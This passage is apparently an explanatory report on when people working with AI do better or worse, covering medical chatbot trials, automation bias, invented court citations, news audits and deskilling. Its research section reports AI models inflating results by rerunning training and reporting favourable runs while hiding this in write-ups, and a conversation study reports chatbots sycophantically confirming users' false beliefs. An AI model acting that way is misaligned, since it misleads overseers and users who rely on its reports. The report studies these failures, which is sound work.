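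An AI agent can misread an experiment, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different company checked the numbers from another 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The analysis also found signs that small studies report larger benefits over people working alone, which may make AI assistance look more useful than it is.

Reviews of medical studies find a similar pattern. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reports an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which AI improved clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. Less experienced clinicians benefited more. For language models in particular, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies published by June 2025. In the two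 that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians with AI did about 5 points better on average. But the range expected in a new study ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is almost useless for predicting what would happen in a particular clinic.

### When assisted people did worse than both

The clearest case of people with AI doing worse than either alone comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. One scenario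 was about a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, which is the main danger for the man with the sore calf.

Some participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Task | AI alone | Control group | People using AI |
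|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most about 48% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | About the same as people using AI | Under 44.2% |

The 48% figure follows from the finding that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a chatbot. On this task, people using a chatbot did worse than people without one and far worse than the chatbot alone.

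The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose the level of care, which is arguably the more important task. The man with the sore calf does not need to know the name of his condition as long as he goes to the clinic. The experiment compares a chatbot with a search engine, which is the real alternative for many patients, so it does not show that people would have done better with no information at all.

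The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, depending on the model. People then left many of the right suggestions out of their final answers.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and in only seven of these did the person supply more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

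The second loss came from choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. People included 1.3 conditions in their answers, of which 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful and held back some information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

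In many conversations the right answer came up and people did not adopt it, so the results can't be explained simply by the AI being too persuasive. But two thirds of the suggestions were wrong, and making people more willing to follow all of them would not have helped much. People needed the AI to ask for missing details and to make clear which possibility mattered most.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions, even where people using them scored below 20% in the experiment. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on this task did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer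 therefore needs to test a medical chatbot with real people, even if it does well with simulated patients.

### Doctors with an AI that knows more

Even doctors, who should be better at using a chatbot because they know which details matter, can fail to benefit from its knowledge. An influential trial from the GPT-4 period, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using only conventional resources.

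The doctors with the model did worse than the model alone, but no worse than doctors without it. More persuasive advice might have fixed this, since the doctors would have scored higher if they had adopted more of the model's reasoning. But making the model more forceful would also make doctors more likely to accept its mistakes.

Other trials have found larger benefits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

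This assistant helped during the conversation, when the doctor could still ask the patient about anything it raised. In the earlier example, a prompt to ask about recent travel would have been enough. However, the comparison favoured the AI because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. The cases were also deliberately difficult, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. When Cusacovich and colleagues counted only the doctor's first diagnosis, the improvement of about 9 points could have been due to chance.

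### What people do when the advice is wrong

Average accuracy may not be the best way to judge these combinations. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 analysis, one referee objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to prevent rare but serious errors. An AI could be more accurate on average, and a person who checks its work could still prevent the few mistakes that matter most.

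Trials that deliberately give people wrong AI advice test whether they can do this. The AI's accuracy on these cases is zero, so people with its advice cannot do worse than both the AI alone and people alone. The useful comparison is with how they would have done without the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early example, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, and the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience protected them only partly, even though the suggestions came without supporting arguments.

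Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points.

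The physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done with none. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which is also far more than a useful system would produce.

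*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study that compared 223 health professionals' decisions with and without advice. Right advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been alone.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) shows how both effects can occur in a combination that succeeds overall. It reanalyses an experiment in which people with AI did better than either people or AI alone on all three decision tasks.

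| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| Second | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Third | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

The AI answered 23 of the questions wrongly, and people did worse with its help than without it on every one. The published averages imply that people alone would have been right about 81%, 85% and 59% of the time on these questions in the three tasks. With the AI, they were right about 70%, 72% and 44% of the time.

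The referee is therefore partly right, because people still corrected many errors that the AI would have made alone. But seeing the AI's answer made them worse at avoiding those errors. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should not assume that they will catch as many as their unaided accuracy suggests.

By a rough calculation from the same figures, people adopted a net 57% to 59% of the AI's corrections, but only 14% to 24% of its errors. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, where GPT-4o argued for its verdicts, the corresponding rates were 75% and 51%. The tasks and measures differ, but wrong advice may well be harder to resist when the AI argues for it.

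How often people agree with a wrong AI can overstate its influence, because people make many of the same mistakes on their own. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded what their assistant would have suggested even when doctors could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, those doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see the suggestion. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8%, though it could be due to chance.

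### Designs that helped

In most of these experiments, the AI gives an answer and the person decides whether to accept it. This arrangement is the hardest for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. Other arrangements avoid that decision or make it easier.

One approach is to divide the work between people and AI. Malone, who co-wrote both large analyses, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that combinations work best when each does the parts of a task it is better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed the division of labour in advance.

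| Arrangement | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapists correct the details of an AI's analysis, and the AI then makes the assessment (Lee and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| The AI classifies some images and passes the rest to a person (Hemmer and colleagues) | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafts a summary and a person edits it (Lai and colleagues, scored out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

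In the first arrangement, the therapists supplied what they knew about the patient, and nobody had to decide whether to believe a verdict. A chatbot could similarly get information from the man with the sore calf by asking him to press on his leg or list his recent journeys.

The second arrangement divides cases by confidence. Hemmer and colleagues trained their AI to estimate both its own chance of classifying each image correctly and a person's chance. The AI kept the images on which it estimated its own chance to be higher. The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that comparing two stated probabilities can fail, but this method goes further because the AI had learned from examples which images people tend to get wrong. It would need new examples whenever the people or the cases changed.

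The third arrangement shows that dividing the work does not always help. People wrote better summaries from scratch than by editing the AI's drafts, perhaps because people stay too close to a poor draft when they edit it. The 2026 analysis, which covered far more experiments, found that combinations of people and AI did better on average when the two had separate tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

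Another approach is to show the AI's reasoning so that people can check it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some received only GPT-4's diagnosis, some a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and some its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who had no AI. The gains of 5 points with the diagnosis alone and 2.5 points with the list could have been due to chance.

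When the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% in the other two groups. The list might seem the safest format because doctors are trained to consider one, but a list with reasons for each entry can look thorough without helping the reader choose. Members of the public had the same difficulty choosing in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

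Radiologists may have done better with step-by-step reasoning because the AI was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with written reasoning, 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists are also experts who can test an argument against a scan, whereas the trust experiments found that longer explanations did not help laypeople tell right answers from wrong ones.

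In the 52 clinical studies, clinicians also gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they first made up their own minds. If the AI is usually more accurate than the clinician, anything that makes the clinician follow it more often will raise average accuracy, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the advice to answer first. Showing the case and the output together could increase the harm when the AI is wrong, and a clinic would need to know how its doctors perform on those cases before choosing to do it.

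People may also improve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments underestimate what people and AI can do together because researchers have neglected how people learn from the results of their decisions. It also points out that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often outperform either alone. An organisation can combine judgements this way without asking anyone to decide how far to trust the AI, provided it has enough past cases to work out how much weight to give each judgement.

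The last option is to let the AI decide alone. In the hotel review experiment, this would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%, and in the trial by Goh and colleagues the gain would have been larger. It makes most sense where the AI is clearly more accurate than people on the kind of cases it will face, and where its rare mistakes do little damage, which is true of fake reviews but not of blood clots. Both trials also gave the AI a complete written case. Someone has to collect that information first, and the experiment with the public shows how much accuracy an AI can lose when a patient does it.

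### Do better models make the problem disappear?

A defender of AI advice can reply that these problems are temporary. Most of the trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or other models of that age, and the best current models make fewer mistakes, so people who follow their advice should come to less harm.

The formula partly supports this. If people keep the answers that the AI confirms, its advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one only where the AI is wrong, so an AI that is wrong 3% of the time can lower their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. A sufficiently accurate AI therefore cannot do much damage on average, however persuasive it is.

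The 3% error rate must be measured on the messages people actually send. The models Bean and colleagues tested named a relevant condition in 95% of complete scenarios, yet people who used them did badly. A newer model could score 99% on complete scenarios and still change little for someone who never mentions a flight. Asking better questions would help him more. Even a low average error rate can be unacceptable if the remaining errors include missed clots.

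Better models also make the other failure more likely. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and follow the AI in half of the cases where they disagree with it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they are right 75% of the time, which is 5 points better than they do alone but 5 points worse than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they are right 82.5% of the time, which is 12.5 points better than they do alone but 12.5 points worse than the AI.

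The two large analyses only loosely fit this expectation. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 in the older experiments and 0.35 in those with generative AI, but the margins of error overlap. The 2024 analysis had shown signs of progress, with the average loss falling from about 0.5 in studies from 2020 and 2021 to roughly zero in those from 2022 and 2023. The experiments with generative AI did not continue that trend.

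Direct evidence on the newest models is scarce. The 2026 analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the models they test. Some of the persuasion experiments used newer models, but the researchers told the AI which side to argue, so its accuracy did not affect the result. A fair test of the defender's reply would repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with a current model, let people describe the problem in their own words, and measure the model alone on the same cases.

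## Evidence from everyday and professional use

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can see how people would have done without the AI. Records of everyday use rarely include either, but they include AI mistakes that people acted on in their own work and lives, when nobody had told the AI to argue for a wrong answer.

### Invented citations in court

The best-documented mistakes are in court filings. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a chatbot can invent a decision that looks real. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

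Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. At the end of that year, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 decisions, 90% of them from 2025. Charlotin had found 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A barrister's separate UK list reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

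New cases now seem to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in a little over half of the fourth. The recent figures may still rise as more cases are found. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin apparently found more than 200 of those after Bloomberg Government's count. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall isn't evidence for Stafford's prediction that people will learn to distrust a misleading AI.

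Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Like the man with the sore calf, they often have no professional to ask and little training to help them notice a mistake. But lawyers make the same error. In an Arizona appeal over a Social Security claim, a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases in a lawyer's brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) reported that three of the citations gave case numbers and real judges' initials for cases that did not exist.

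Some of Charlotin's entries for people without a lawyer record only a court warning, but some lawyers have had to pay fines or costs. A tribunal ordered an Ontario lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state has changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

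Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, and lawyers have a professional duty to do so. Many still filed cases invented by AI, which suggests that people can skip the check when an answer looks professional. The lawyers may also have been busy, and a court record doesn't show which explanation is right.

The database also can't show how often AI misleads lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, and there is no matching count of the wrong citations that lawyers produce without it. Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes only cases in which a court discussed the problem, so the database misses filings that fooled everyone and most arguments that cite real cases but quietly harm the client. Specialised tools don't completely solve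 the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article which found that legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Answers about the news

Audits of chatbots can measure how often they err, which the court database cannot, because the auditors choose the questions and count all the answers. The BBC led one of the largest audits, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. According to EBU (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

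Many of the answers counted in the 45% figure may have been true but badly sourced, so it is not an error rate. The 20% figure is closer to what "unreliable" means here. According to the full EBU report, the chatbots had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study, and they have changed again since 2025.

A newer audit found fewer serious faults. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For the first report, the charity's staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, and some described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

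A reader has little reason to suspect such an answer, because an old benefit rate looks just like a current one. Repeating the questions also revealed inconsistencies. A person who asks once and gets a wrong answer does not know that the same chatbot might have answered correctly the next day.

Neither audit gave journalists' own articles to the same graders, so there is no human baseline. Public broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers and have an interest in how the chatbots perform. An audit of answers also does not measure whether anyone believed them. The audience is large enough for that to matter. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that a fifth of UK adults now use AI tools to follow the news.

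### How many people check

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

In 2026, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click the links in its answers (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether people have become more or less careful.

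Not checking is sometimes reasonable, since verifying a recipe or an answer one already knows to be true would waste time. The 66% includes workers who used an unchecked summary once as well as those who never check anything. The surveys also don't compare how often people check AI with how often they check other sources. Few people look up the references in a newspaper article, and many employees pass on a colleague's figures without checking them.

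Incentives may explain part of this. According to a March 2026 paper described by Axios, service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. But people still miss errors when somebody is paying attention. Axios also reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

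### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Court records and surveys reveal little about what happens in private conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. A smaller Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for several risks, including whether a conversation could give the user a distorted view of reality. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

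Severe cases were rare. In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, the AI did something like confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by saying that the AI had opened their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. By the study's estimate, the 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

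The AI rarely introduced the false belief. More often it agreed with what the user already thought, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer, such as what another person was secretly feeling. The user then built on the answer and asked for more. Tests of models have found the same sycophancy, but in these conversations people had something at stake.

Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures also include cases where people let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them, so they are not rates of false belief.

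In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests why it was hazardous for OpenAI to train its GPT-4o update on such ratings. Moderate and severe risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

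The study probably misses ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot tells a man that his calf is only strained, and he never mentions his flight, the conversation contains no sign of the mistake. The rating model may also share the chatbot's errors, because both are versions of Claude. Someone who later regrets following the advice may never return to say so, a limitation the study reports. For these reasons, 0.048% is probably a lower bound.

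The human figure is also hard to estimate. Friends validate each other's suspicions too, but nobody has rated 1.5 million of their conversations to measure how often. A friend might agree less readily the tenth time, but this study can't establish that.

### Research that sounds better than it is

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, where a persuasive write-up could hide a weak result from the people who decide what to do next. The research group Epoch AI tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a complete research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen.

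GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were.

They did this partly by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting a favourable one. Training is partly random, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. If scores typically vary by one point around their average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Both models wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

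The write-ups also described at length new techniques that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". This resembles the paltering in the conspiracy experiments, where accurate statements still misled people. A fact-checker checking the write-ups line by line could have missed the problem, and the researchers had to examine the work behind them to find it.

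In the other trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the AI's papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The AI did all the engineering, including many experiments, but it abandoned promising ideas after small tests and drew broad conclusions from the failures. The papers were not persuasive. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the AI had hidden or misrepresented its results. If anything, it dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The trial therefore supports the view that AI research can be weak, but not the view that good writing hides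 the weakness.

Both trials used judges who were unusually hard to fool. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, and Epoch AI's researchers could read the models' working notes. Most readers have neither advantage, and even expert reviewers are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which a major AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

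The comparison with people is also incomplete. Researchers run extra experiments and oversell their findings too, and Epoch AI did not measure how often they do so under the same pressure. Its trial covered one task, and the other trial had only two reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models have since appeared, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

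### Proofs that a computer can check

AI did far better in mathematics in 2026, and readers did not have to rely on how convincing it sounded. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications as the table grows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

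Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fluent explanation makes no difference. In the earlier formula, someone who accepts only what passes the check has a switch rate close to zero for wrong answers, so a more persuasive AI can't lower their accuracy.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend, and Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but said it had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Epoch AI found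 the same fault in its models' write-ups, and no proof checker would have caught either one.

Most advice can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. For the man with the sore calf, a scan comes close because it shows whether he has a clot regardless of the chatbot's argument, but he has to go to the clinic to get one.

### When the human baseline falls

A comparison with people also depends on how good people are at the time, and using AI may change that. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others,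 depending on the date.

The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors were all experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

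Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. The study had no centres that went without AI over the same period, and the patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over many years, though doctors could start searching less carefully within weeks if they got used to waiting for the system to mark a growth.

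Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the AI. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unassisted examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors' earlier rate. Whether the AI appears to help therefore depends on which baseline a hospital uses, though either difference could be due to chance.

The same thing can happen to any argument that uses human performance as a baseline. Suppose doctors judge 70 of 100 sore calves correctly and an AI judges 65 correctly, so the AI fails the comparison. If the doctors come to rely on the AI and their unaided accuracy falls to 60%, the same AI now passes. Suppose they also follow it in half of their disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy with the AI is then 62.5%, which looks like an improvement on 60% even though they used to get 70% right without help. To avoid this, a hospital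 would have to record its doctors' accuracy before they start using the AI, or compare them with similar doctors who don't use it.

AI may also affect people who have yet to learn the skill. In a Yale study described by Axios, first-year medical students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the notes generally held up, but 21% of the students thought the tool might make them worse at learning to write good notes. Confirming this would require testing them later without the tool.

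### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

Some deployments have made people more accurate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, and others did not. The tool reviewed the patient's record during the visit and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, but the clinician made the decisions.

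Independent physicians then graded the records of a random sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so if 30 of 100 visits had contained an error, a 16% reduction would leave about 25.

This is better evidence than most records of real use, because it includes similar clinicians working without AI. The tool's design also avoids several problems seen in the experiments. The clinician knows which details to record and forms a view first, and the tool interrupts only when it detects a possible mistake. For the man with the sore calf, a red light might appear because the notes did not say whether he had travelled recently.

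OpenAI helped run the study, which tested a tool built on its own model. The physicians graded written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes rather than better care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ detectably between the two groups. The study also doesn't show how accurate AI Consult would have been alone, or how often its wrong alerts changed a right decision, so the two switch rates remain unknown.

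Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from it. If so, the human baseline rose in Nairobi, though it may have fallen in Poland. Having the same clinicians work without the tool for a period would test whether they had kept what they learned.
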